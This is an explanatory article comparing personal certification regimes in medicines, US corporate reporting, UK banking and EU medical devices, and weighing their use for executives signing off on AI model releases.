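# Personal certification of launch safety by named executives

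## What a personal certification is and what its parts are

In a personal certification, a named individual signs a statement and is personally responsible if it is false or based on careless work. In the European Union, a specialist called a Qualified Person must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company certify every annual and quarterly report. British banking law and European medical-device law also rely on named individuals, but require less signing.

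Proposals to bring the practice to artificial intelligence respond to a gap in personal accountability. An AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, but can generally approve the release of a powerful new model without signing anything comparable. Tsetis's *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), an article by a supplements entrepreneur who now invests in AI companies, centres on this contrast. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) makes the broader complaint that AI companies report on the capabilities, safety tests and readiness of their own models with no outside check and no personal liability for misrepresentation. Drawing on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law behind the certifications of financial reports, it proposes combining personal certification with independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls,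 which are a company's procedures for making sure that its staff follow its rules and that its reports are accurate.

### The five parts

The signer is the individual whose name is on the certification. Lawmakers can choose someone close to the work or someone with power over it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU guideline on releasing medicines, requires the signer, called a Qualified Person, to have detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility. US securities law instead requires certification by top officers, who control the budget and the staff but have probably seen little of the underlying bookkeeping.

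The certified claim is the exact statement the signer vouches for, and it can be narrower than outsiders expect. A Qualified Person certifies that a batch complies with good manufacturing practice and with the medicine's marketing authorisation, the licence under which the company sells it. The company that holds the licence remains responsible for the medicine's safety and efficacy over its lifetime. In US corporate reporting, the claim is broader but qualified. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put the Sarbanes-Oxley certification into effect, requires each officer to state that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that its financial information fairly presents the company's condition. The officer makes both statements "based on his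 or her knowledge". This phrase is a knowledge qualifier, which limits a statement to what the signer knows or believes.

Another part of a certification is the evidence that reaches the signer, since nobody in these jobs sees everything first-hand. Annex 16 lists 21 matters that the Qualified Person must secure, from audits of manufacturing sites to test results on the finished product, and it allows trained staff or third parties to do the work. The Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system but needs continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". Similarly, the SEC has officers certify that they have designed "disclosure controls and procedures" to bring material information to them, and that they have evaluated these controls within the 90 days before filing. Where evidence passes through several layers of management, subordinates may sign their own statements,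 called sub-certifications, on which the senior signer relies.

A release gate is a rule that a product may not be released until the certification is signed. Medicines have a strict one. An uncertified batch stays at the factory or moves under quarantine to another approved site, and the manufacturer needs safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock. A US company report has a gate only in the sense that the filing must contain the certification; no product release depends on it.

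The personal consequence is what the signer stands to lose. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) allows member states to suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. A US officer who certifies falsely faces action by the SEC and private plaintiffs. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley added a separate certification, which an SEC release reprinted by vLex places in federal criminal law.

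| Part | Medicines (EU) | Corporate reporting (US) | Banking (UK) | Medical devices (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Qualified Person | Chief executive and finance chief | Senior manager | Person responsible for regulatory compliance |
| Certified claim | Batch meets manufacturing rules and its licence | Report is accurate, to the officer's knowledge | Description of the manager's own duties | No general certificate |
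| Evidence | Batch records, test results, site audits | Disclosure controls | Internal reporting and records | Quality system and technical files |
| Release gate | No sale before certification | Certification must be in the filing | None for products | Conformity check before release |
| Personal consequence | Possible suspension | SEC action, private suits, criminal provisions | Fine or prohibition | No penalty in the device article itself |

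The banking and device columns fit the scheme loosely. In the UK, *Part 4 Conduct of persons working in financial services sector* of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 requires an application to appoint a senior manager to include a statement of the areas that the person will manage. The statement describes a job and does not certify anything the bank has done. This requirement may loosen, because the UK Treasury proposed to remove the detailed statutory rules on such statements, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026). The penalties are a significant fine or a prohibition, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*. On devices, *Person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, explains that regulators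 wanted "an identified individual" to ensure that released devices comply. That person must see that checks happen, which is a weaker duty than signing a certificate for each device.

### Company declarations, audit opinions and liability by office

A company can declare something without any individual vouching for it. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning their written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. All of these duties fall on the developer, so if a report turns out to be false, the state can pursue the company but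 has no individual signer to hold responsible.

A signed promise also differs from a certification. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on to a White House plan for internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the plan as self-regulatory. A pledge to adopt controls concerns future conduct and does not assert that a particular model has passed a particular test, so a failed model would not make the pledge false the way a bad batch can make a certificate false.

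An audit opinion asserts facts, but it comes from outsiders who did not make the decision under review. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first US state law to require such an opinion from AI developers. From January 2028 at the earliest, each large developer must retain an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each deviation and assesses internal controls. This partly answers the complaint in *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* about missing outside checks. However, an annual compliance review need not coincide with any release, and no executive puts their name to it.

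Rules can require both an audit and a certification. The legal publisher FindLaw's summary of the US reporting rules lists management's annual report on internal controls, the independent auditor's attestation to that report, and the executives' certifications as separate items. In medicines, the audit informs the certification. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person should know the outcome of any audit with critical impact on quality before certifying the batches it affects.

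Executives can also be liable because of the office they hold, even if they made no statement. Section 66A of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the regulator to act against a senior manager when the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred, and the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. British practitioners call this the "reasonable steps" test. Tsetis's account of answering for his supplements because he ran the company is another example of liability by office. An AI law that uses this kind of liability can reach an executive who says nothing, while one that requires certification gives investigators a dated statement to compare with what the signer knew.

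### What supporters expect from a signature

Supporters expect a signature to make the signer ask questions. The SEC described the burden of its rule as "reading and thinking critically about each quarterly and annual report" and advised companies to set up a committee to decide what they must disclose. Tsetis writes from experience that personal exposure leads an executive to worry about whatever the safety checklist omits.

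It is harder to credit the signature alone with deterring false statements. The SEC acknowledged that these officers were already responsible for the company's disclosures as signatories, and already liable under general antifraud rules. The certification added a fixed text that the officer may not change even trivially. This removed some excuses, since an officer who has certified that they reviewed a report will struggle to claim later that they never read it.

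A signature also gives investigators a starting point. One stated purpose of batch release in Annex 16 is to ensure that the Qualified Persons involved and their records are "readily identifiable" after a quality defect or a recall. This benefit is modest, but it is probably the most secure of those that supporters claim, because it does not depend on the signer behaving differently.

Finally, the signer gains grounds to refuse. A manager can overrule an employee who thinks a batch is not ready, but a Qualified Person can stop the sale by withholding certification. Much of this power comes from the release gate, since without one the company can ship anyway. It also depends on the signer keeping the job after refusing, so EU device law bars a manufacturer from putting its compliance person at a disadvantage for doing the work properly.

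### What critics fear

The most common fear is that signing becomes a formality, and the SEC's own estimates give this some support. The agency estimated that certification would add five hours of company time to each annual report from a foreign company. For the main form that such companies use, this raised the yearly total for all filers from 581,748 hours to 586,248, an increase of less than 1 percent. The SEC assumed that companies already had procedures for gathering the information. A paperwork estimate made in advance is weak evidence of how executives behave, but the SEC evidently did not expect officers to investigate deeply themselves.

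Scapegoating is another risk, because the one person named can be blamed for failures that many people share. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* discusses a Mr Hunter, who at various times carried out some or all of the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and finance chief. The law firm treats the case as unusual for that reason, and observes that a single senior manager is unlikely to be solely responsible for failures of systems and controls. Some regimes address this risk by dividing responsibility in writing. Annex 16 lets several Qualified Persons share the work on a batch if they all formally agree a document setting out who is responsible for what.

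A signer may also become too cautious. Someone who bears the loss from a bad release and gains little from a good one has reason to delay both. Regulators can reduce this caution by allowing some tolerance. For example, a Qualified Person may certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation in manufacturing if the registered specifications are met and an assessment concludes that the impact is negligible. In Britain, complaints have been more about the burden of the rules than about excessive caution. The *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, reports a widespread desire to streamline the rules without undermining their benefits. It is unclear how far the worry about excessive caution applies to AI executives, since many of them hold stakes large enough to give them a strong incentive to release.

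The remaining objection is that a law may require a claim that nobody can know to be true. Tsetis concedes that no one can guarantee the safety of an AI system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, shows how demanding such a claim could be. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill assigns this assessment to licensed independent organisations. An executive who had to certify the same claim might sincerely believe it but have no way to know whether it is true.

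### What the release of a model involves

Launch safety is hard to certify partly because no specification lists everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do. A medicine, by contrast, has a specification that existed before the batch did, and a laboratory can test the batch against it. A general-purpose model, which the statutes call a foundation model, is trained on broad data, produces many kinds of output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. SB 53 counts it as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations.

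Before release, a developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer then tests the model, adds safeguards and decides who gets access. Customers may reach the model through the developer's app or through an interface for other companies' software. The developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. SB 53 uses "deploy" for all these routes, defining it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

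A release gate placed only at deployment would miss a developer's internal use of a model, which can begin before any customer sees the model or happen without it ever being sold. SB 53 therefore treats internal use separately. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The FRONTIER Act also lists deployment and internal use as separate decisions.

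Models also change after release, so a certification has to specify which version it covers. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a change is substantial. Under the FRONTIER Act, the term covers significant changes in how a developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or fine-tuning capability or releasing the weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write the criteria.

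## Batch release of medicines by a Qualified Person

The Qualified Person certifies one numbered batch of a medicine at a time, so there is little doubt about which version of the product a certificate covers. Uncertified batches may not be released for sale within the European Union or for export. PharmTech's trade article *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* treats the single responsible individual as a basic concept of European medicines law.

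### The current directive and its replacement

Directive 2001/83/EC still governs the role of Qualified Person. It requires each manufacturer to have one available (Article 48), sets the qualifications (Article 49), lets people who did the work under older rules continue (Article 50), lists the duties (Article 51) and provides for discipline (Article 52).

A new EU directive will replace the 2001 rules on batch release. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines, reports that the European Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, that the new directive (2026/2649) enters into force on 23 December, and that most of its provisions apply from December 2028. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists exceptions to that date, including measures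 against shortages and controlled trials of new regulatory approaches, but none concerning Qualified Persons. Manufacturers will therefore continue to release medicines under the 2001 rules for about two more years.

The reform keeps batch release by a Qualified Person and adjusts its details. The Council of the EU's compromise text of the directive (2026) covers the Qualified Person in Articles 151 to 154 and puts the qualifications in an annex. In March, the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, described the content as final in its slides *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026) but warned that legal references could still change, so the published directive may number these articles differently.

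### Who may sign

A company needs a manufacturing authorisation to make or import medicines, separate from the marketing authorisation for each product. The European Parliament and Council require a company to have the services of at least one Qualified Person before it can obtain a manufacturing authorisation, and Article 48 requires it to have those services "permanently and continuously". If a small manufacturer's only Qualified Person resigns, its finished medicines must stay in the warehouse until a successor starts.

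The current directive requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology, with some allowances for differences between national degrees. The course must cover subjects such as analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. The candidate also needs at least two years with a licensed manufacturer, analysing medicines and checking their quality. A Qualified Person has therefore done the kind of laboratory work they later receive reports on.

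The European Commission expects Qualified Persons to be able to prove continuous training in the type of product they certify, its production processes and changes to the manufacturing rules. A degree and two years in a laboratory do not prepare anyone to certify every kind of medicine, and even someone who has spent a career on tablets would have a lot to learn before certifying a vaccine.

The reform broadens the entry requirements for Qualified Persons. The text from the Council of the EU adds biotechnology, biomedical engineering and chemical engineering to the accepted subjects. It also widens the required two years of experience beyond laboratory analysis to include supply chains, quality systems and the contents of licence applications, which is closer to what the job now involves. The company and the Qualified Person must both ensure that this experience suits the products, and the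 Qualified Person must live and work in the EU. The new conditions may not make it easier for manufacturers to find candidates. The trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* found no "real relief" in them.

### From production to the register

Batch release has three stages. Someone checks how the factory made and tested the batch, the Qualified Person certifies it, and the company moves it into saleable stock.

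The checking often begins at several sites, because one factory may press the tablets and another pack them. Under the European Commission's Annex 16, each manufacturing site in the EU needs its own Qualified Person. At a site that does only part of the work, that person signs a "confirmation" that the site followed good manufacturing practice and its written agreement with the company that ordered the work. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch may rely on these confirmations and share responsibility with the people who signed them, or take responsibility for every stage alone.

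The certifying Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any extra duties under national law, and that the certification is in the register. The points that concern the quality of the medicine are all among the 21 that the Qualified Person may delegate. Some concern the origin of the materials. The Qualified Person should have a record of the whole supply chain, preferably as a diagram, going back to the makers of the starting materials and including subcontractors for critical steps such as sterilisation. Others concern the factory, where the processes must still be in their validated state and somebody must have assessed the effect of any change. Most of the rest concern the batch itself. Its records must be complete, its test results must meet the specification, and any investigation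 into it must have gone far enough to support certification.

A Qualified Person who delegates work remains responsible for it. When an outside firm carries out an audit, the European Commission says the report must describe in detail each area the auditors covered. The Qualified Person should make sure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and should have access to the documents needed to judge whether to keep relying on the supplier. A Qualified Person can therefore meet the standard without ever visiting a supplier, but only if someone has evaluated the audit report.

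Each batch of medicine imported into the EU must undergo a full analysis in a member state, including a measurement of at least all the active substances, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country. The company may take the samples at the foreign factory, but only after it has audited the site and shown scientifically that such samples represent the batch as it arrives. It must also periodically analyse random samples taken after importation. These rules keep the Qualified Person from depending entirely on the foreign manufacturer's results.

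The new directive will also extend the Qualified Person's responsibilities to decentralised manufacturing, in which smaller sites carry out some of the work under a central site's authorisation. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the central site's Qualified Person must supervise the smaller sites, audit them regularly with periodic visits, and send the authorities a yearly list of changes. That person's resources must be in proportion to the number of sites and their activity, evidently because one person can vouch for only a limited number of sites.

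Once satisfied, the Qualified Person enters the certification in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. The model certificate in Annex 16 consists of the product, the batch number, the destination countries, the certifying statement, and the signer's name, signature and date. According to *EU-GMP*, another trade article, the European Medicines Agency let national authorities decide whether the signer may certify batches away from the site.

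After certification, release is a stock control step. If the goods are at another site, the European Commission requires that site to receive formal and unambiguous notice of the certification, following steps the two sites have agreed in advance. To keep uncertified stock from being released, the company can simply use labels and a separate storage area, or it can use a computer system it has validated for the purpose.

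### A batch with an unexpected deviation

A rule that blocked every batch not made exactly to plan would destroy a lot of good medicine. Suppose a marketing authorisation requires the granules for a tablet to be dried for 60 minutes, but a faulty timer leaves one load in the dryer for 75. The tablets made from that load pass every test in the specification, and a supervisor then notices the extra drying time in the batch record.

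Under the European Commission's rules, the Qualified Person may consider certifying this batch only if the active substance, the other ingredients, the packaging and the finished tablets all meet their registered specifications, which they do. The company must also thoroughly investigate and correct the root cause, in this case by replacing the timer and finding out why nobody spotted the fault sooner. Its assessors must then assess the risk and find that any effect of the 15 extra minutes of heat on the tablets' quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. They also consider whether to add the batch to the company's stability programme, which tests stored samples over time, in case the heat has shortened the shelf life.

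Small changes to the facts can change the answer:

| Change to the example | May the Qualified Person certify the batch? |
|---|---|
| The tablets dissolve too slowly to meet the specification | No. The allowance applies only if the batch meets its specifications |
| The factory dried the granules for longer on purpose, to try out a new method | Not under this allowance, which covers only unexpected deviations |
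| The assessors cannot tell whether the heat did any damage | Not until they can conclude that the effect is negligible |
| The product is a biological medicine, such as a vaccine | Possibly, but the assessors must consider that any departure from the approved process can have unexpected effects |
| The company wants to keep the longer drying time | It may have to apply for a change to the marketing authorisation |

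The annex permits certification when every condition is met, but leaves the decision to the Qualified Person.

The allowance is hard to reconcile with the certificate's wording. The signer of the model certificate states that the factory carried out all the manufacturing stages "in full compliance" with the rules and the marketing authorisation, which is not literally true of granules that dried for 75 minutes instead of 60. The seven items include no space for deviations, so a wholesaler or a foreign regulator who sees only the certificate will not learn that one occurred. An inspector can find the explanation in the batch records. "Full compliance" has in effect acquired a technical meaning that includes departures the company has investigated and judged harmless. This is a sensible way to run a factory, but a patient reading the certificate would probably not realise that the phrase covers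 such departures.

### What the signer vouches for and what stays with the company

When Qualified Persons certify a batch, they state as fact, without a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", that it complies with good manufacturing practice and with the marketing authorisation of the country where it will be sold. This is demanding for someone who has delegated most of the checking. They can reasonably make the statement because it covers events that have already happened, staff recorded them at the time, and the marketing authorisation provides a written standard to check the batch against.

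Others are responsible for everything beyond this claim. Regulators decided that the medicine's benefits outweighed its risks when they granted the marketing authorisation, and the Qualified Person does not reassess this for each batch. If patients report a previously unknown side effect in the third year of sales, the company that holds the authorisation has to deal with it, and the certificates for the batches those patients took remain true.

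The manufacturer also has duties. The text from the Council of the EU requires it to audit the makers and distributors of its active substances regularly, itself or through a contractor, and to assess the risks of the other ingredients. The text also treats manufacturers as producers under EU product liability law, so a patient harmed by a defective medicine can claim damages from a company with assets instead of relying on the savings of an employed pharmacist.

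### Sanctions against the signer

Article 52 requires member states to ensure that Qualified Persons do their duty, either through administrative measures or by making them subject to a professional code of conduct. Member states can also suspend a Qualified Person before anyone has established fault. This can hurt the employer too, since a factory with only one Qualified Person cannot release anything during the suspension.

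The reform closes a possible gap involving people who sign for several manufacturers. Under the Council of the EU's text, a suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a person suspended at one manufacturer could not keep signing at the others.

The article on discipline leaves fines and prison terms to national law. Germany's Medicines Act, for example, makes it a crime to put dangerous medicines on the market, which could apply to a Qualified Person who releases one.

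Under the directive, a Qualified Person can be disciplined for failing to carry out the duties of the post, but not for a bad outcome alone. This protects a careful signer, because a certificate without a knowledge qualifier can turn out to be false even when nobody was negligent. If a laboratory technician fabricates a test result and hides the fabrication well, the Qualified Person who relied on it has certified something untrue but may have done everything the rules require.

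### Valsartan: a batch can pass every test and still be contaminated

In July 2018, European regulators began to recall medicines containing valsartan, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The active substance from a Chinese supplier contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The impurity resulted from a change the supplier had made to its manufacturing process. The specification did not include a test for NDMA because nobody expected it to be there, so a contaminated batch could pass every required test.

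Even a conscientious Qualified Person probably could not have stopped these batches. Of the European Commission's 21 points, the one on test results did not help, because it only compares the product with its specification. The point on manufacturing changes requires somebody to evaluate the impact of each change, but an evaluation covers only the chemical reactions that the evaluators think of. The people best placed to think of them worked for the supplier, at least one company removed from the signer. An audit of the supplier might have turned up the change, but the auditor would have had to ask an unusual question about the chemistry to see the danger.

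The certificates may have been correct about the specification. The part about good manufacturing practice is more doubtful, because a supplier who changes a process arguably ought to work out what new impurities could form. If so, the supplier broke the rules and the certificates were wrong, although the people who signed them had no reason to suspect it. Either way, the Qualified Person was not much to blame, and a patient who had taken the tablets for years would have been no better off.

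The case shows the limit of certifying conformity, because the signature attests that a batch meets a standard and protects only as well as that standard does. The specification still catches the faults that chemists have learned to look for, which are presumably the common ones. Once regulators add a limit for a newly discovered impurity, every later batch has to meet it before a Qualified Person can sign. (A general-purpose AI model has no comparable specification to amend.) Until the limit is added, the paperwork is still useful, because a company that has documented its supply chain can work out which batches contain the suspect ingredient and recall them.

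### A signer on the company's payroll

The Qualified Person usually works for the company whose products they can block, and the law does not require them to be independent of it. An individual who holds a manufacturing authorisation and has the required qualifications may act as their own Qualified Person. The text from the Council of the EU imposes the duties "without prejudice to their relationship with" the manufacturer, so the legal duty applies alongside the employment contract. A manager can still decide the Qualified Person's salary and promotion.

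Pressure from managers probably matters little when a batch has failed a test, because the Qualified Person has no discretion and can point to the rule. Deviations leave more room for pressure, because whether one is "negligible" is a matter of judgement and a refusal may lose the company a whole batch. Colleagues notice a blocked batch the same day, but if a batch that should have been blocked causes harm, the harm may be slow to appear or hard to trace. A Qualified Person who wants to stay on good terms with colleagues therefore has a reason to find deviations negligible. Personal sanctions are a reason to be stricter, but they are uncertain and may come years later.

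The law gives the Qualified Person some support. Under both the current directive and the reform, the manufacturer must enable the Qualified Person to do the job, and the new text gives all the necessary resources and access to the premises as examples. The manufacturer must also inform the authority immediately if it replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly. This makes it risky to dismiss someone for refusing to sign, since the regulator will learn of the change and may ask about it. The law offers less protection against less visible methods, such as letting a contract run out. The articles on the Qualified Person in the Council of the EU's text also contain no equivalent of the protection that EU device law gives a manufacturer's compliance person.

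Larger manufacturers may employ several Qualified Persons, which creates another loophole. If one declines to certify a batch, a manager could take it to a colleague. The second signer must take account of any deviation that could affect compliance, and so should see the same investigation file. But the European Commission's annex does not require the company to tell the second signer, or the regulator, that the first one refused. Requiring companies to record refusals in the register alongside certifications would close this loophole with little extra work, and inspectors could then see which batches were certified after a refusal.

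## Chief executive and finance chief certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to sign the certifications. Only the board of directors outranks the chief executive, whereas a Qualified Person is usually an employee whom more senior managers can pressure.

### Why Congress wanted signatures

The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. Jeffrey Skilling, its chief executive until that August, told Congress in February 2002 that he had not known of anything improper. In June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of everyday costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Bernard Ebbers, who had run WorldCom until April, testified at his trial that he had left the accounting to others.

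The SEC (2002) proposed officer certification that same June, arguing that it would improve the quality of disclosure and investors' confidence. The Act became law on 30 July, before the public comment period ended on 19 August, and section 302 gave the SEC 30 days to put certification rules into force. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company cannot weaken the certification by moving its legal home abroad.

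Juries convicted Ebbers in 2005 and Skilling in 2006 under fraud laws, so prosecutors did not need a certification to convict them. Section 302 is more original in making officers answer for the system that is supposed to keep them informed.

### The section 302 certificate, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose the head of sales at a software company secretly gives a customer a letter allowing it to cancel a $40 million order. The accounts department has not seen the letter and counts the order as revenue. The chief executive does not know about the letter either, and she is about to sign the six-paragraph certification that the U.S. Code prescribes.

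In paragraph 1 she states that she has reviewed the report. She has, so this is true.

In paragraph 2, she states that, based on her knowledge, the report contains no material untruth or misleading omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and $40 million of doubtful revenue probably qualifies. Her statement is still accurate even though the report is wrong, because it covers only what she knew.

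In paragraph 3 of the certification, the officer states that, based on her knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts conform to accounting standards, but paragraph 3 does not mention those standards. An officer who knew that the accounts followed every accounting rule but were still misleading could not truthfully sign.

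Paragraph 4, on internal controls, is stricter because it has no knowledge qualifier. The signing officers take responsibility for the controls and state that they have designed them so that material information reaches them, evaluated them, and given their conclusions in the report. The chief executive's ignorance of the letter protects her under paragraph 2, but under paragraph 4 she has to explain why nobody told her. If the company requires sales staff to declare side agreements and spot-checks their contracts, she can reasonably answer that even well-designed controls sometimes fail. If it has no such procedure, or if nobody carried out the evaluation she described, she may have certified something false.

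The SEC's rules adjust this paragraph of the Act, which refers only to "internal controls", by distinguishing two overlapping kinds. Internal control over financial reporting protects the accounts, for example by requiring a second person to approve large payments. Disclosure controls cover everything the report must contain, including lawsuits and business risks. In 2003 the SEC also allowed officers to certify that they had supervised others in designing the controls, and replaced the 90-day window for the evaluation with a fixed date, the end of the period the report covers.

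Under paragraph 5, the officers state that they have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or other employees with a significant role in the controls. If the manager who approves sales contracts has faked $900 of travel expenses, the officers have to report it. The amount wouldn't matter to investors, but someone who fakes expenses may also be willing to hide a cancellation letter.

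In paragraph 6, the officers state that they have indicated in the report whether there were significant changes to the controls after the evaluation, including any repairs to weaknesses.

The officers do not certify in any of the six paragraphs that the business is sound. If an airline has three months of cash left, its officers can truthfully certify a report that discloses this, but their certificate would be false if they knowingly left it out. Investors decide whether to own shares in such an airline. If section 302 were copied for AI models, executives would likewise certify to the public that their company had described its model's risks accurately, but not that those risks were acceptable.

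### Section 906 and its criminal penalties

Section 906 requires the same two officers to provide a second, shorter certificate with every periodic report that contains financial statements. According to the U.S. Code, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
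|---|---|---|
| Certified claim | The report is accurate and fair, and the officers have evaluated the controls and disclosed problems to the auditors and audit committee | The report complies with reporting law and is fair |
| Knowledge qualifier | On accuracy and fair presentation only | None in the required statement |
| Enforcement | Civil action by the SEC | Criminal prosecution |
| State of mind | Unsettled | Knowing, or knowing and willful |
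| Maximum penalty | Civil penalties | $5 million and 20 years in prison |

The required statement in section 906 has no knowledge qualifier, but under the penalty clause an officer commits a crime only by certifying a report while knowing that it does not meet the requirements. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine, 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer certifies "willfully", it rises to $5 million, 20 years, or both.

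The section does not define "willfully." In federal criminal law the word often means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful. On that reading, the higher tier covers a finance chief who knows that signing is a crime, and the lower tier covers one who knows the profits are false but thinks the certificate is routine paperwork. Few finance chiefs of public companies could plausibly claim to have thought that.

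The section is titled "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to people who certify. A finance chief who doubts the figures and refuses to sign commits no crime under the penalty clause, although the company then cannot file a complete report. They may lose their job for refusing, but refusing is much safer than signing a report they know to be false.

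### Auditors and the audit committee

The officers sign the same kind of certificate four times a year, but outside accountants audit only the annual accounts. They review the other three sets, which takes much less work. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposed rule on how often companies must report, distinguishes sharply between a review and an audit. In an audit, the accountants give an opinion on the accounts. In a review, they look for signs that the figures need material changes, but do not gather enough evidence to say whether the figures are fairly presented. The officers still certify that the quarterly figures are fairly presented, so they vouch for more than the accountants do in those quarters.

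Section 404 of the Act provides for both management's annual report on internal controls and the auditor's attestation to it. Only larger companies need the attestation, according to *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*, a guide from the accounting firm Weaver. At those companies, an officer who certifies each quarter that the controls are in order has to expect the auditor to test them at the end of the year.

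The audit committee is a group of independent directors who hire the auditor and oversee its work. Paragraph 5 of the section 302 certificate is supposed to keep the committee informed, but it depends on the officers to report problems that may embarrass them, and officers who are running a fraud will not report it. The Act therefore also prohibits officers and directors, and anyone under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor to make the accounts misleading. Only the SEC can enforce that prohibition in civil proceedings.

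Most of the work of certification happens before anyone signs. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for company lawyers, advises that officers sign at the end of a careful process that they can demonstrate afterwards. Large companies often collect sub-certifications from division heads to support this process. Zito (2020), in *SOX302 Certifications*, wrote that senior managers "universally" reviled the certifications and the internal control report, especially at smaller companies with fewer resources for compliance.

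### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, founder and chief executive of the Alabama-based rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that inflated the company's earnings by about $2.7 billion over several years. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, including Weston Smith, who had admitted to false certification.

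Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

The verdict was an awkward start for a law passed after other executives had claimed ignorance. Section 906 punishes only a signer who knows that the report is false, so prosecutors had to prove what Scrushy knew, much as they would have without his signature. His lawyers could also attack the finance chiefs as confessed criminals hoping for shorter sentences. Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, and factors unrelated to the certificate may have swayed some of them. Still, the case shows that a signature does little to prove knowledge when the signer blames the people who prepared the report.

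Scrushy did worse in civil court, where a plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. In 2009 an Alabama judge, ruling in a lawsuit on behalf of HealthSouth's shareholders, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

### SEC v. Jensen

The SEC can enforce the section 302 certificate without a criminal prosecution, but for some years it was unclear whether a false certificate violated SEC Rule 13a-14, which requires officers to sign the certificate but does not expressly require it to be true.

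The question reached an appeals court in a case involving Basin Water, a small Californian water-treatment company. Its chief executive, Peter Jensen, and finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, left in 2008, and the company then restated its 2006 and 2007 accounts. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Position on SOX 304 Clawbacks Adopted by Ninth Circuit*, the SEC sued both men for fraud and false certification and sought to recover some of their pay.

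In 2012 the trial judge read the certification rule literally and held that it gave the SEC no claim against officers who certify false reports, as Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Supports Expansive Interpretation Of SOX 304* recounts. An officer could therefore comply with the rule by signing a certificate they knew was false, although they might still be liable under other laws. In 2013, after a non-jury trial, the judge also rejected the SEC's claim to recover pay.

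The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed both rulings in August 2016. It first held that the SEC can sue officers who sign false or misleading certifications. McLaughlin (2016) explains that the court compared the certification rule to the rules that require companies to file reports. Those rules do not explicitly require the reports to be truthful either, but courts had long treated a false report as a violation, so the Ninth Circuit found an "implicit truthfulness requirement" in the certification rule too. It added that officers must have a sufficient basis for believing their certifications are accurate.

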